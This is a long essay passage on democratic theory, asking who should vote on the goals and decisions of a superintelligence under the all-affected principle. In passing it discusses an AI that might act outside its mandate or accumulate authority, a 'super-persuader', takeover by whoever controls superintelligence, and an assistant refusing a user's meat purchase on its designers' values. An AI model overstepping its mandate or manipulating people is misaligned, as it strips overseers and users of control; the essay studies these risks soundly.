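The billionaire in Fung and Gray's example fires sulphur into the atmosphere everyone shares, so he is the closest analogue to a single powerful machine. Fung and Gray also consider a version in which the United States is a well-run democracy whose people fully support him because they expect to gain. People abroad who suffered worse storms would still have had no say, so better government in America would not satisfy the all-affected principle.

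The billionaire's decisions differ in reach, however. Deciding whether to start and how far to cool the planet changes the weather everywhere. Where the gun is placed matters mostly to the neighbours, because of the noise. Whether the crew replaces a worn barrel on Tuesday or Friday affects hardly anyone outside the base, as long as the amount of sulphur stays the same.

Sulphur released to cool the climate spreads, so nobody can use it to cool only Texas. Most of a superintelligence's tools would have more local effects. A machine that repairs one village's pump, for example, doesn't change the next village. The analogy with geoengineering therefore works well only for decisions that act through something everyone shares, such as the climate or the superintelligence's own goals.

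Some people in the example gain from a milder climate. Lagerspetz would give them no say, because he thinks that only harms create a right to participate. Two reasons theorists give for the principle are that a say lets people protect their interests and that it lets them govern themselves. *The All-Affected Principle and the Question of Asymmetry* argues that neither reason supports counting only harms. This argument has more force for a superintelligence than for a billionaire, because if only harms counted, a superintelligence could improve everyone's life in ways it alone had chosen and nobody would have a right to a say, even about which improvements to make.

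### From a shared risk to a shared decision

Several writers on AI assume that building a superintelligence would affect everyone, but they draw different conclusions from this. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) give the example of a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If somebody builds a superintelligence, she shares the risk that it destroys humanity, so they conclude that fairness entitles her to a matching share of the benefits if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risk itself, especially where nobody could compensate them afterwards. Goodin's third-best arrangement, which compensates people for decisions they had no part in, would be useless against extinction because nobody would be left to compensate.

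So the girl gets a share of the wealth but no part in deciding whether to run the risk. Bostrom and colleagues do want power to stay widely spread, because they think most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. This is a good reason to guarantee people control over their own circumstances, but that guarantee doesn't give them a share in choosing the system's goals.

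They also doubt that political participation would keep all its present value. Participation can bring information into a decision, make the decision reflect people's interests, and be good in itself. If a superintelligence knew everything the voters know and could predict their preferences without asking them, as it might, only the third reason would remain. It might also be a "super-persuader" that could talk almost anyone into almost anything, so a unanimous worldwide vote to approve such a system would prove very little if it took place after the system was switched on.

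Lazar and Pascal (2024), in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?*, define AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the median human at every cognitive task. They argue that the choice to build it will profoundly affect everyone, but that a few people at even fewer companies are making it, which they call "self-evidently undemocratic". They think the public should decide whether to build AGI at all, as well as what safeguards to attach, and they cite human cloning as a technology that societies have managed to hold back. In their view, companies that invite the public to comment on their models offer too little, because the companies still control the agenda.

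This applies Goodin's step about the agenda to a company. Lazar and Pascal write about what democracies should allow, and their "We, the People" sounds like the public of a single country, but their premise covers more people than that. If people deserve a vote on AGI because it will affect them, the girl in Azerbaijan deserves one too, and a referendum in the United States would have the same fault as the well-governed version of the cooling project.

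*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explicitly proposes a worldwide constituency. A superintelligence would first work out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were, then act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky argues that the programmers deserve no larger vote than anyone else, but admits that they would still be making a choice, since "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." Even if they included everyone, they would be answering the boundary problem.

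A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, argues that the list should include all living humans, even young children and uncontacted tribes, because they will live in the future that the system shapes and it would be unfair to ignore them because they are powerless. It adds that rivals could settle on "everyone now alive" without a fight because it is a simple group. A commenter on the same page doubts this, noting that others could argue for counting everyone who has ever lived, or for weighting people by their current influence.

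The proposal isn't quite egalitarian in practice. Arbital suggests a safeguard under which the improved wishes of the project's contributors, weighted by how much each contributed, could veto the result for humanity as a whole but not change it. The rest of humanity doesn't actually take part, because the system consults only a prediction of what people would want, so the proposal, like Habermas's test, falls short of the all-affected principle. Yudkowsky expects direct voting to take over gradually, as people's decisions come to match their improved wishes.

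Both accounts count the wishes of everyone in the world, but only on a narrow range of decisions. Yudkowsky thinks humanity's improved wishes should settle a small set of background rules, comparable to laws of nature, and not every detail of people's lives. He would also require more agreement to steer humanity towards one particular future than to rule one out. In Arbital's example, nearly everyone would want the system to prevent their destruction, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should leave the toppings alone.

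### The readings applied to three decisions

Suppose the system's founders have not yet decided whether to build it or what goals to give it. Once it is running, it may adopt a standing rule that drinking water takes priority over irrigation. It must also choose how to supply water to a town of 4,000 people, either by laying new mains for $8 million or by digging a canal that would take water from 500 farmers upstream. The money would come from a budget the system already holds. The table shows whom each reading of the all-affected principle would include.

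| Reading | Founding decision | Rule on drinking water | The town's water supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual effects | Everyone, if the system is built | Everyone, most of them slightly | 4,000 or 4,500, depending on the choice |
| Possible effects, options on the ballot | Everyone | Everyone | 4,500 |
| Possible effects, any use of the resources | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |
| Foreseeable effects, within authority and capacity | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone under an open mandate, 4,500 under a closed one |
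| Stakes threshold, options on the ballot | Everyone | People in dry regions | 4,500 |
| Weighted votes, options on the ballot | Everyone, nearly equally | Everyone, with most votes in dry regions | 4,500, according to stake |

Every set of goals would change the prospects of everyone alive, if only by exposing them to the risk that Bostrom and colleagues describe, so the choice would affect all of humanity whichever electorate made it. The equation E = A(C(E)) therefore has exactly one solution, the whole world, and the circularity objection no longer applies. The exception is a vote against building the system, which preserves the status quo and so affects nobody if only actual effects count. Comparing the options with each other, as Arrhenius does, removes this exception, because everyone has a great deal at stake in whether the system gets built.

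If the principle includes everyone who could possibly be affected, the electorate already includes everyone, so widening the agenda cannot add anyone. The founding also meets Hultin Rosenberg's conditions if a company is legally and practically able to build the system. The risk is foreseeable, since leaders of AI companies warn about it.

A threshold would not exclude anyone from the founding either. If the system had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, each person on earth would face about the same odds of disaster as the city downwind of the reactor, and the expected number of deaths would be 8 million. Weighted votes would be nearly equal, because everyone's life is at stake. Bostrom and colleagues observe that a fast transition might save people who would otherwise die of old age before it came, so a woman of ninety may have more to gain from haste than a child, and less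 to lose.

The rule on drinking water could ruin a farm in a dry region. Elsewhere it would slightly change the price of food, as would any alternative rule. The actual, possible and foreseeable readings of the all-affected principle therefore include everyone who eats food from the market, which is nearly everyone. A threshold for how much someone must be affected leaves only the people in dry regions. Weighted voting still gives a shopper in a rainy country a vote, but one with very little weight.

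Other standing rules would have different electorates. A rule about avalanche warnings would concern far fewer people, while everyone would have a serious stake in a rule about what the system may do without asking. Goodin argues in his chapter that people who deal with one another often do better to agree on standing rules than to bargain afresh each time, which is a reason to expect the system to handle much of its business through rules.

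For the town's water supply, only the widest reading includes the whole world automatically. On the actual reading, the farmers belong to the electorate if the canal wins but not if the mains do, so the electorate again depends on the result of its own vote. The possible reading includes them either way. They would also pass any reasonable threshold, because they could lose their livelihoods. A threshold or a system of weights gives this result only if it considers just the two options on the ballot. If the $8 million might go to anyone, anyone might have a large stake in it.

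### A tenth of a cent

The opportunity-cost argument starts from the fact that money spent on the mains can't go to anything else. Dividing the cost by the world's population gives

$8,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = $0.001

or a tenth of a cent each. If the system raised the money through an equal levy on everyone, each person would really lose this amount. The actual reading would then include the whole world unless it ignored sums so small, as any sensible threshold would.

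As with the other town's $600,000, Goodin's argument doesn't depend on such small effects. The system could instead give the $8 million to any 4,000 people on earth, and each would get $2,000, as much as it would spend on each resident of the town.

The large figure depends on assuming that a particular person is already on the list. If the system drew the 4,000 names by lot, each person's chance would be one in 2 million, and a one-in-2-million chance of $2,000 is worth a tenth of a cent. A stranger's expected stake in the concentrated gift is therefore the same as in the levy. Goodin's amendment about probable effects doesn't take these odds into account.

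Weighted voting handles this case well. If money measures stakes, the rest of the world has a combined expected stake of $8 million in the lottery, which is what the mains cost. If the mains are worth $5,000 to each resident, the town's combined stake is $20 million and it wins. If they are worth $1,500 each, its stake is $6 million and it loses. Including everyone then tests whether the mains are worth their cost. With equal votes, 8 billion people could deprive the town of water for an expected gain of a tenth of a cent each.

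A capable planner, though, would probably know what else it would do with the money if it didn't lay the mains, so it would not draw lots. Suppose the next project on its list is a clinic in Malawi for 3,000 patients. Those patients have a serious stake in the town's decision, so the electorate is the town, the farmers and the patients, 7,500 people in all. The rest of the world has no stake in that decision. But everyone would have a claim to a say in the order of the list, because the order is a standing rule that governs all the system's spending.

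The total budget would also pass a threshold for everyone, even though no single decision would pass one for people outside the area it served. If the system made a million decisions on the scale of the mains, it would spend $8 trillion, or $1,000 for every person alive. That is about a tenth of world output in 2017, which Bostrom and colleagues put at $81 trillion.

A superintelligence might also weaken the opportunity-cost argument by making resources abundant. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if the economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, 5% of its output could give every person $40,000 a year. An economy that rich could pay for both the mains and the clinic, so the patients would lose nothing to the town. People's interests would then conflict in this way only over things that stayed scarce. For example, two groups might want different uses of the same lake, and more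 wealth wouldn't let both have what they want.

### What remains when capacity no longer limits

To apply Hultin Rosenberg's conditions, let M be the set of options that a body has authority to choose, and K the set that it is able to carry out. The options that determine the electorate are those in both sets:

L = M ∩ K

For most public bodies, K excludes much of M. Suppose a water ministry has authority to relieve thirst wherever it occurs but owns only forty lorries. It can reach only the towns on its own roads, so people elsewhere have no stake in what it does. A superintelligence with the same authority can reach everywhere that people are short of water. K then contains almost everything in M, so L is nearly the same as M. The electorate has grown from part of one country to much of the world, even though the wording of the mandate hasn't changed.

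Requiring that effects be foreseeable would also exclude fewer people under a superintelligence, because it could foresee more of a decision's effects. In the reactor example, it might have found the crack in the rock, and the villagers with wells would then have had a vote.

Only limits on the superintelligence's authority would then keep the electorate for a particular decision small. Probably no court could hold it to such limits, so they would have to be part of its own goals. Assuming it does as humanity instructs, the limits could work, but they would be part of the founding decision or a standing rule, and everyone has a claim to a say in either.

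One such limit would give every town a fixed share of the system's resources. A town of 4,000 would get one two-millionth of the total, to spend as its residents wished. The clinic in Malawi would no longer be an alternative use of the town's money, because the town could not send the money there and the system could not take it back. The 500 farmers would still need a say in the canal, but the rest of the world would not. Without some such limit, Hultin Rosenberg's reading gives the same result for the town as Goodin's widest one.

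### One system or an open mandate

The superintelligence described here is single and able to act on almost anything. We can change one of these features at a time to find out which enlarges the electorate. An open mandate lets a system act anywhere and on any subject, while a closed mandate confines it, for example to one town's water. The table shows the electorate for a particular decision if we count every option the system is able and authorised to choose.

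| | Open mandate | Closed mandate |
|---|---|---|
| One system | Everyone | People within reach of the mandate |
| Two hundred systems | Everyone, for each system | People within reach of each mandate |

Suppose two hundred systems exist, all equally capable and with open mandates. Any of them could have built the clinic instead of laying the mains, so each has a possible agenda that includes everyone. The argument then gives each system its own worldwide electorate. But if a single system has authority only over one town's water, its electorate is the town and the farmers. On this test, whether a system's electorate is worldwide depends on its mandate, not on how many systems exist.

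The number of systems affects how much a person loses when one of them decides against her. Suppose one of 200 systems decides not to build a clinic that some patients need. If each of the other 199 had an independent 2% chance of building it, the chance that none of them would is 0.98^199, or about 1.8%. The patients would then have little at stake in what any one system did. But the chances are independent only if the systems have different priorities. If they all ranked the clinic equally low, the patients would be no better off than under a single system.

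Number matters much more if a claim to a vote comes from coercion rather than from effects. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) ask whether the people an AI affects or moral experts should set the constraints on its behaviour. They think the more promising argument for letting the public decide is that it could prevent illegitimate coercion. For example, an AI assistant might refuse to buy meat because its designers disapprove of meat. The assistant would then impose the designers' values on its user without giving her an order.

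Whether the refusal coerces her depends on her alternatives. Steingrüber and Baum say that if she can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, it coerces her no more than a bowling club's dress code does. If everyone has to shop through that one assistant, she cannot avoid it. A choice between differently designed systems could therefore remove the coercion without a vote. Steingrüber and Baum recommend combining expert judgement with public participation, and adding safeguards against monopoly and against systems that are too alike. They also doubt that a vote would always help, because people who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too weak to constrain an AI.

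The problem therefore comes from having only one system if the argument rests on coercion, but from the system's open mandate if it rests on effects. Being able to choose between systems protects only the people who use them. Switching assistants doesn't help someone whose harvest fails because another person's AI has cooled the planet. The number of systems also makes no difference when they are first created, if each new one brings its own risk of killing everyone.

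Several systems could still help indirectly, by making closed mandates easier to enforce. Bostrom and colleagues define a "singleton" as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top, able to defeat any threat to its supremacy and to control matters such as taxation and territory. Nobody outside a singleton could enforce a limit on it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping advanced AI available to many parties, so that power doesn't become irreversibly concentrated.

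A mandate can also grow without anyone breaking it. Lazar and Pascal expect that if AGI governs better than people do, people will let it choose which tasks to pursue and later let it set their priorities. Eventually they might give it "a blanket authority to prioritize, decide and act on our behalf." Each extension might look like a minor administrative choice, but it would add to what the system could do and to the number of people with a stake in how it used its powers. An extension of the mandate should therefore be counted with the founding decision as one that reaches everyone, even if it at first applies only to one town's water.

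### Who is taking the founding decision

No worldwide electorate has voted on whether to build a superintelligence. A few companies are gradually deciding this themselves as they continue to develop more capable systems. Lazar and Pascal argue that a company's board of directors cannot adequately represent all the people whose lives AGI would change. They add that once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company, the investors' financial interests will determine its agenda, whatever its legal structure.

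Besides closer democratic oversight, they favour a "public option", which would work purely in the public interest alongside the private laboratories. This would answer the complaint about investors. But if a single state paid for it, that state would presumably choose its goals, and people elsewhere would have no more say than they have now.

A 2025 public statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in," which is close to asking for a vote. The phrase doesn't specify which public has to agree. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so even unanimous American support would leave out nearly everyone who would bear the risk. A prohibition would also affect everyone, including people who might have lived longer with the system's help.

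There may also be little time to settle whose agreement counts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns of a takeover by whoever controls superintelligence, and argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to drive very rapid technological progress. After that, a worldwide vote on the system's goals could take effect only if the people already controlling it accepted the result.

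## What a worldwide electorate would decide

An electorate that includes everyone still needs an agenda. *Democratizing global ‘bodies politic’* argues that democratic theorists have mostly concentrated on choosing the right population and should also ask how much public power a democratic body ought to have. That question applies directly to Goodin, who concluded in 2007 that nearly everyone should ideally vote on virtually everything. In his 2024 chapter in Fung and Gray, a worldwide electorate would vote on much less.

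### Goodin's private sphere and tiers of government

Goodin extends the electorate beyond state borders but keeps two restrictions that he thinks governments already accept. The first is limited government, under which no majority, however large, may decide certain private matters. He doesn't say exactly what belongs in this private sphere. People usually define it by appeal to rights, autonomy, privacy and dignity, and some would extend it to associations.

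The second is decentralisation, or "subsidiarity" in the European Union's terms. Local bodies handle whatever they can handle effectively and efficiently, and higher bodies take on only what lower ones cannot or will not do. Goodin would therefore create a higher tier of government with authority only over matters that cross borders, and give everyone affected across those borders one vote for its representatives. A foreigner affected by a state's laws would not get a vote in all of that state's elections.

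Goodin doesn't present this as a retreat from his 2007 argument, and formally it isn't one, because the two restrictions limit what people vote on, not who may vote. But the chapter also relies on the idea that some matters are "genuinely of purely local concern", and under the 2007 argument almost none are, since any town could have spent its money on strangers.

Goodin thinks neighbours should settle local matters because they still affect one another often, certainly and in many ways. A stranger who might have received $1,000 from a distant town has no such dealings with it. One could reconcile the two positions by saying that the whole world has a claim to every decision and delegates most of them to save time, but that is not Goodin's reason. Anyone who accepts his test of what is local gives up the widest reading of the principle for ordinary decisions, even if the 2007 conclusion still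 holds for who may vote on shared matters.

### Why the next-largest group may not be second-best

Goodin needs his two restrictions because, as Lagerspetz argues, we cannot derive boundaries from an ideal that has none. But if the restrictions determine the boundaries, then our answer to the boundary problem is the restrictions rather than the all-affected principle.

Including as many people as we can doesn't help either because, as Lagerspetz argues, the next-largest group isn't necessarily second-best. Suppose the world would be a poor choice to decide on a footbridge in a town of 4,000 because hardly anyone has seen the bridge. Hardly any of the state's 50 million citizens have seen it either, so the town may be a better choice than the state.

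This is a strong objection to the widest reading, but we can conclude more from a narrower one. Suppose a dam would affect 30,000 people: the 4,000 in the town, 6,000 elsewhere in the state and 20,000 across the border.

| Electorate | Affected people included | Share of its voters who are affected |
|---|---|---|
| The world | 30,000 | 0.0004% |
| The state | 10,000 | 0.02% |
| The town | 4,000 | 100% |
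| The 30,000 people in the valley | 30,000 | 100% |

The principle doesn't rank the state against the town, because the state includes more of the affected and the town includes fewer of the unaffected. It plainly ranks the valley above both. Lagerspetz allows his opponents to reply with a different version of the principle if the same intuitions support it, and this version seems to qualify. His objection still applies when we have to choose between existing units, or when we count everyone who might have benefited from the money as affected.

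A single superintelligence could make some of these choices unnecessary, because a system that serves everybody doesn't need to divide humanity into peoples. It would still need to separate the issues a worldwide electorate should decide from those that smaller groups should. Lagerspetz observes that even a successful world democracy would leave most issues to regional, national or local bodies, and that the most committed cosmopolitans would agree.

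Voters would have time for only a small share of the system's decisions, even if it made worldwide ballots almost free. If it made a million decisions a year and each voter spent one minute on each, voting would take 16,667 hours, nearly twice the 8,760 hours in a year. Someone who spent an hour a week could vote on 3,120 decisions, about 0.3% of the total. The system could predict her votes on the rest, but then she would have had no part in those decisions. Somebody must therefore decide which questions go to everyone, which go to smaller groups and which are not put to a vote.

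### A town's request about its river

Suppose a town of 4,000 asks the superintelligence to raise a flood bank along its river. The bank would keep the town dry, but during a severe flood it would send more water towards 6,000 people downstream in another country. Everyone votes for their own safety. If the request counts as local, only the town votes and the bank is approved, but if it counts as shared, the people downstream vote too and the bank loses by 6,000 votes to 4,000. Whoever rules on whether the request is local therefore decides whether the bank is built.

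Neither the town nor the people downstream should make that ruling, since each would choose the answer that wins them the vote. The system is better placed to predict the effects, and it might predict that the bank will raise the worst floods downstream by five centimetres. But that prediction wouldn't settle whether five centimetres is enough to entitle 6,000 people to a vote. If the system set that threshold itself, it would be choosing whose instructions to follow.

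A worldwide ballot on the ruling would let people with no stake in the river decide the outcome, and they could harm the people it affects. It would also take up everyone's time with a question that arises in every river valley. The most defensible arrangement is probably for an independent body to apply a general rule that everyone had a say in making.

That division fits the number of people each decision affects. The ruling's effects on this river matter to the same 10,000 people who have a stake in the bank. But the ruling also sets a precedent, so everyone has a claim to a say in it. If the body holds that five centimetres of extra floodwater is too little to make a decision shared, everyone who lives below somebody else's flood bank may lose a vote, and someone will soon apply the same reasoning to smoke and noise.

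Some theorists would go further and let the worldwide electorate set every boundary between political units. In the same collection, the political theorist Anna Stilz quotes Arash Abizadeh's view that the self-government of particular peoples derives from that of a global demos. Stilz replies that if a future world democracy merged the Navajo Nation into a larger polity against its members' will, they would have no reason to accept the decision as binding. On her view, freedom of conscience and choice of occupation limit what a majority may decide in the same way. For example, neither the town nor the world should vote on whether a resident may be baptised in the river.

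These limits do not come from the all-affected principle, so a defender of worldwide voting has to justify them on other grounds. They also do not resolve the flood bank case, because both communities have a reasonable claim to govern themselves and the same water runs through both.

Calling a matter shared may not help the people it is meant to protect, either. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. In a joint vote, 30 million Peruvians who want the jobs could outvote 10 million Bolivians who want clean air. She thinks a regulatory commission where Bolivians could contest decisions, but not vote on them, might treat them more fairly. Likewise, if only 1,000 people lived below the town, a joint ballot would approve the flood bank by 4,000 to 1,000. Those 1,000 people would do better with a hearing before a body that could order a lower bank.

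### Whether humanity could give an instruction

Even with the agenda settled, a worldwide electorate might be unable to use its vote. List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009), in *Can there be a global demos?*, distinguish who belongs to a demos from whether that group can act. They think humanity is a plausible candidate for a demos on global issues, because those issues affect everyone. To function as one, it must also be capable of being organised democratically as a state-like agent that forms preferences and acts on them. In practice, this requires what they call external coherence and internal cohesion.

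External coherence means that the group's preferences don't contradict one another. In List and Koenig-Archibugi's example of how this can fail, the world is divided into three roughly equal groups with different views on climate policy.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes many Europeans | All countries cut emissions | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts |
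| Includes some of the world's poor | Only rich countries cut | No country cuts | All countries cut |
| Includes climate sceptics | No country cuts | All countries cut | Only rich countries cut |

Two thirds of the world prefer cuts by all to cuts by the rich, two thirds prefer cuts by the rich to no cuts, and two thirds prefer no cuts to cuts by all. A superintelligence that asked for humanity's instructions would therefore find no option that beats both of the others. It could hold two votes, putting the winner of the first against the remaining option, but whoever chose the order would determine the policy, even though each vote would be fair. If the first vote were between cuts by all and cuts by the rich, the final result would be no cuts. Starting with cuts by the rich against no cuts would lead to cuts by all, and starting with cuts by all against no cuts would lead to cuts by the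 rich.

List and Koenig-Archibugi don't expect cycles to happen often. If every possible combination of preferences were equally likely, cycles would become more probable as the number of voters and options grew, but even slight departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. Studies have found surprisingly few cycles in real electorates, though as far as List and Koenig-Archibugi knew, none had looked at preferences across national borders.

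Getting rid of the cycle isn't enough. If the second group grew to more than half of the world, its ranking would become the majority's and the cycle would end, but the world would be as divided as before. Internal cohesion, which is meant to capture what is still missing, requires "meta-agreement", a shared understanding of what the dispute is about. People can still want different things, except perhaps on a few fundamentals such as basic rights.

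One sign of meta-agreement is that the options can be placed on a single line, such as from most action to least, so that everyone likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black proved that majority preferences then contain no cycles, and that the median voter's favourite beats or ties with every alternative. In the climate example, the sceptics break the pattern by ranking the middle option last. List and Koenig-Archibugi measure cohesion by the largest share of the group whose rankings fit one line, which here is two thirds.

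They also describe a case where cohesion seems to have grown. When governments began negotiating over an International Criminal Court in the 1990s, one group wanted a strong, independent court, another wanted one that answered to the UN Security Council, and a third wanted a weak court or none. Their likely rankings formed the same kind of cycle as in the climate example. In July 1998, 120 states voted for a strong court, 7 voted against and 21 abstained. Scholars of the negotiations attribute much of this agreement to years of discussion involving a coalition of more than 800 non-governmental organisations.

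List and Koenig-Archibugi call the case illustrative, and it can't support a much stronger claim. They had to treat governments as stand-ins for their populations, and the conference chair helped produce the outcome by putting forward a single package with some concessions to the doubters. Agreement on one court also took years. The case is encouraging for a worldwide electorate that decides very few questions, but rather discouraging for one that is supposed to vote on virtually everything.

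### "No global demos, no global democracy"

Sceptics often compress their doubts into this slogan. Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, finds four different claims in it:

1. Global democracy is undesirable, because no decisions apply to everyone.
2. It is infeasible now.
3. It will always be infeasible.
4. People could reach it only at an unacceptable moral cost.

She rejects the first claim because climate change and international trade affect everyone, and border controls and property law coerce people worldwide. She answers the third by pointing out that large democracies already manage without strong solidarity among all their citizens, and that diverse federations such as India and Canada have held together. She adds that worldwide parties could help voters with complicated issues, much as national parties do.

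Valentini accepts only the second claim. She imagines a democratic climate organisation that votes to apply the polluter-pays principle, which requires the United States to take in millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. It is hard to imagine such a vote, and even harder to imagine the United States complying. But she argues that an ideal can be worth pursuing even if it is out of reach today. Abolishing slavery once looked impossible too, and giving up on it for that reason would have helped to keep it impossible.

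A superintelligence would change the second claim and the fourth in opposite directions. If it carried out collective decisions itself, their enforcement would no longer depend on each government's willingness to obey. But the peoples of the world would still lack the mutual trust that Valentini thinks a working democracy needs. A system able to impose the majority's decision on a country that rejected it might well destroy what trust there was.

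Superintelligence makes the fourth claim more troubling. In the version Valentini considers, a people forms by resisting a central despot, so a global people would need a global despot first. She answers that this need not be the only path, since communities might instead unite for security, or citizens might gradually democratise the bodies that already govern trade and finance. Both alternatives take time, and a small group that controlled the first superintelligence could become that despot long before either was complete. Its subjects might then have no means of resisting.

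Nili, in *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform*, thinks that debating who belongs to the demos distracts from the case for changing the world's institutions. Basic morality already rules out a racist constitution, so we don't need a theory of the demos to condemn one. We also don't need such a theory to see that poor and oppressed people may have a powerful claim to live in a richer country. Nili suspects that Goodin's own case rests on a belief prior to the boundary problem, that our duties to fellow citizens get all their force from our duties to people in general.

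This is persuasive about trade, borders and poverty, and it carries over to part of the founding decision. We can object to a company risking eight billion lives without settling who belongs to the demos. But reformers can make a trade treaty fairer without solving the boundary problem, whereas the designers of a system that follows humanity's collective instructions have to specify whose instructions it collects and on which questions.

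### A superintelligence with a limited office

Goodin's tiered system depends on the highest tier staying within its assigned role. Rost (2026) examines whether it could do so if a superintelligence occupied that tier, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. In the arrangement Rost describes, a constitution confines the system to a specified domain, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Lower institutions keep full authority over everything they haven't expressly delegated. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve the system's role, and that role lapses unless they renew it periodically.

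Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, and still finds four structural failures. People may be unable to follow its reasons, which undermines its legitimacy. They may also be unable to contest its decisions effectively, which leaves them dominated even if it treats them well. The system's authority also tends to grow, and if it breaks down, everything that depends on it fails together.

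That last failure bears directly on Goodin's second restriction. He sends a matter upwards when local bodies can't handle it effectively and efficiently. A superintelligence would handle nearly everything more effectively than any council, so his test would send it nearly everything. Rost concludes that efficiency can't keep the upper tier small, and that only the value of self-government gives a principled reason to leave matters to local bodies.

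Some of this pressure comes from treating making a decision and carrying it out as one job. The town can choose how high its flood bank should be and leave the engineering to the system. The system's greater engineering skill is a reason to let it build the bank, but doesn't give it, or a worldwide electorate instructing it, a better claim to choose the height. Goodin's efficiency test works much better if we use it only to determine who carries out a decision, and determine who makes the decision by people's stakes in it.

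Rost identifies three ways the limits could still fail, and each could happen with the river. Councils might voluntarily hand flood control to the system because it does the job so well. A disastrous flood might push the system to act outside its mandate, and grateful survivors might approve afterwards. Or the mandate might be vague, since rivers affect farms and farms affect food prices everywhere. The remedies are a constitution that is hard to amend, emergency rules agreed in advance, and independent judges to decide where one tier's authority ends.

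The EU already has a weak version of the third remedy. National parliaments can object that a proposed EU law interferes in matters they should handle themselves, and if enough of them do so within eight weeks, the European Commission must reconsider. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but attributed the withdrawal to a lack of political support, and could legally have gone ahead. A town that could only ask a superintelligence to reconsider would have very little protection.

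Binding rulings would be better, but Rost finds that checks throughout the arrangement tend to fail together, because they all depend on people being able to assess what the superintelligence does. Ordinary checks on power can compensate for one another, so a secretive central bank may still have to answer to a legislature. Judges who wanted to know whether a flood bank would harm the people downstream might have no forecast except the superintelligence's own.

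The worldwide electorate could depend less on the system by using cruder rules. For example, it might decide that everyone who lives in a river's catchment votes on any major work along it. Anyone with a map could check whether the system had applied the rule. But the rule would include people on high ground who face no flood risk, and leave out a fishing port down the coast that depends on the river's salmon. A finer test, based on predicted effects, would make fewer such mistakes, but voters would have to rely on the system to count them.

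## Whether being affected is enough for a vote

Goodin's argument begins from the claim that people should take part in making decisions that affect their interests. Thresholds, weighted votes and tiers of government are ways to control the consequences of this claim without rejecting it. If the claim is false, a superintelligence could change every life on earth without those changes giving anyone a right to vote.

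### Choices that belong to someone else

The best-known counterexamples are in Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), a defence of a state that does little beyond protecting people's rights. Four men propose marriage to a woman. Her answer will greatly affect all of them, as well as anyone else who hoped to marry one of the four, but nobody thinks the five should vote on whom she marries. In the second case, the conductor Arturo Toscanini leads an orchestra that depends on him for its income. If he retires, most of the musicians will probably end up in much worse jobs, yet they have no right to a say in his decision. In the third, a man lends out his bus for a year. The borrowers arrange their lives around it, and when he returns they demand a say in what happens to it. Nozick thinks their demand has no merit.

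Nozick concludes from these cases that some decisions that affect a person violate that person's rights, such as a decision to kill or rob them, and are morally forbidden whoever votes for them. Others belong to somebody who has a right to make them. He doubts that the remaining decisions are enough to justify a larger state.

Stilz argues in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle* that two of the usual ways of narrowing the principle do not help in the case of four suitors who want to marry the same woman. The suitors would pass Warren's threshold, because being able to marry the person you love surely matters to your self-development. Giving votes in proportion to each person's stake would give the woman the largest share and the suitors smaller ones, but it is hard to believe that the suitors should have any. They could even outvote her. If her stake is 100 and each suitor's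 is 30, the four of them could vote by 120 to 100 that she must marry one of them.

Stilz extends the point to organisations. Harvard turned down 35,315 applicants in 2016, more people than it had students and teachers. If those applicants had all voted on admissions, the university would probably have had to let them in. The Navajo Nation's choice of the language of instruction in its elementary schools affects textbook salesmen and English teachers elsewhere, but Stilz thinks the decision belongs to the Navajo alone. A defender of the principle can exempt all such cases, as Goodin does when he protects a private sphere from majority decisions. Stilz replies that who may decide then depends mainly on an account of people's rights, rather than on who is affected.

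These examples show that an effect, even a large one, doesn't always bring a right to a say. They are convincing because we already know whose decision it is. The woman decides because it is her life. Nobody has a comparable claim to choose the goals of a system that will act on everyone. A company may own the computers, but that doesn't give it a claim over the eight billion lives it would put at risk. Under Nozick's own distinction, a serious risk of killing people looks closer to the decisions that morality forbids than to those that belong to the decider. If so, each person would have a complaint that no majority could override, which would protect them more than a vote.

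Nozick's example of the lent bus is a closer parallel to a superintelligence already in use. Suppose its owners offer its services to the world's farmers and later want to withdraw them. Nozick sides with the bus owner because the loan improved the borrowers' position and because everyone would have accepted his terms if asked at the start. Neither reason applies to a farmer who had to use the system because all her buyers did, and who can no longer farm as she did before. Nozick also says that people who choose to move to or stay in a privately owned town have no right to a say in running it unless the owner has granted one, but people who have nowhere else to go have not chosen to stay.

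### A hearing or a reason in place of a vote

In *Constituting the polity, constituting the demos*, Owen rejects Nozick's dismissal of the principle's appeal but doesn't conclude that affected people should generally vote. He considers two arguments for including them, one based on how people's interests interlock and the other on the need for power to track those interests. He concludes that both support only a duty to justify decisions to the people they affect. A suitor might then deserve an honest explanation without having any part in the choice. Nozick leaves room for something similar, since he allows that the woman should perhaps consider how her answer will affect her suitors.

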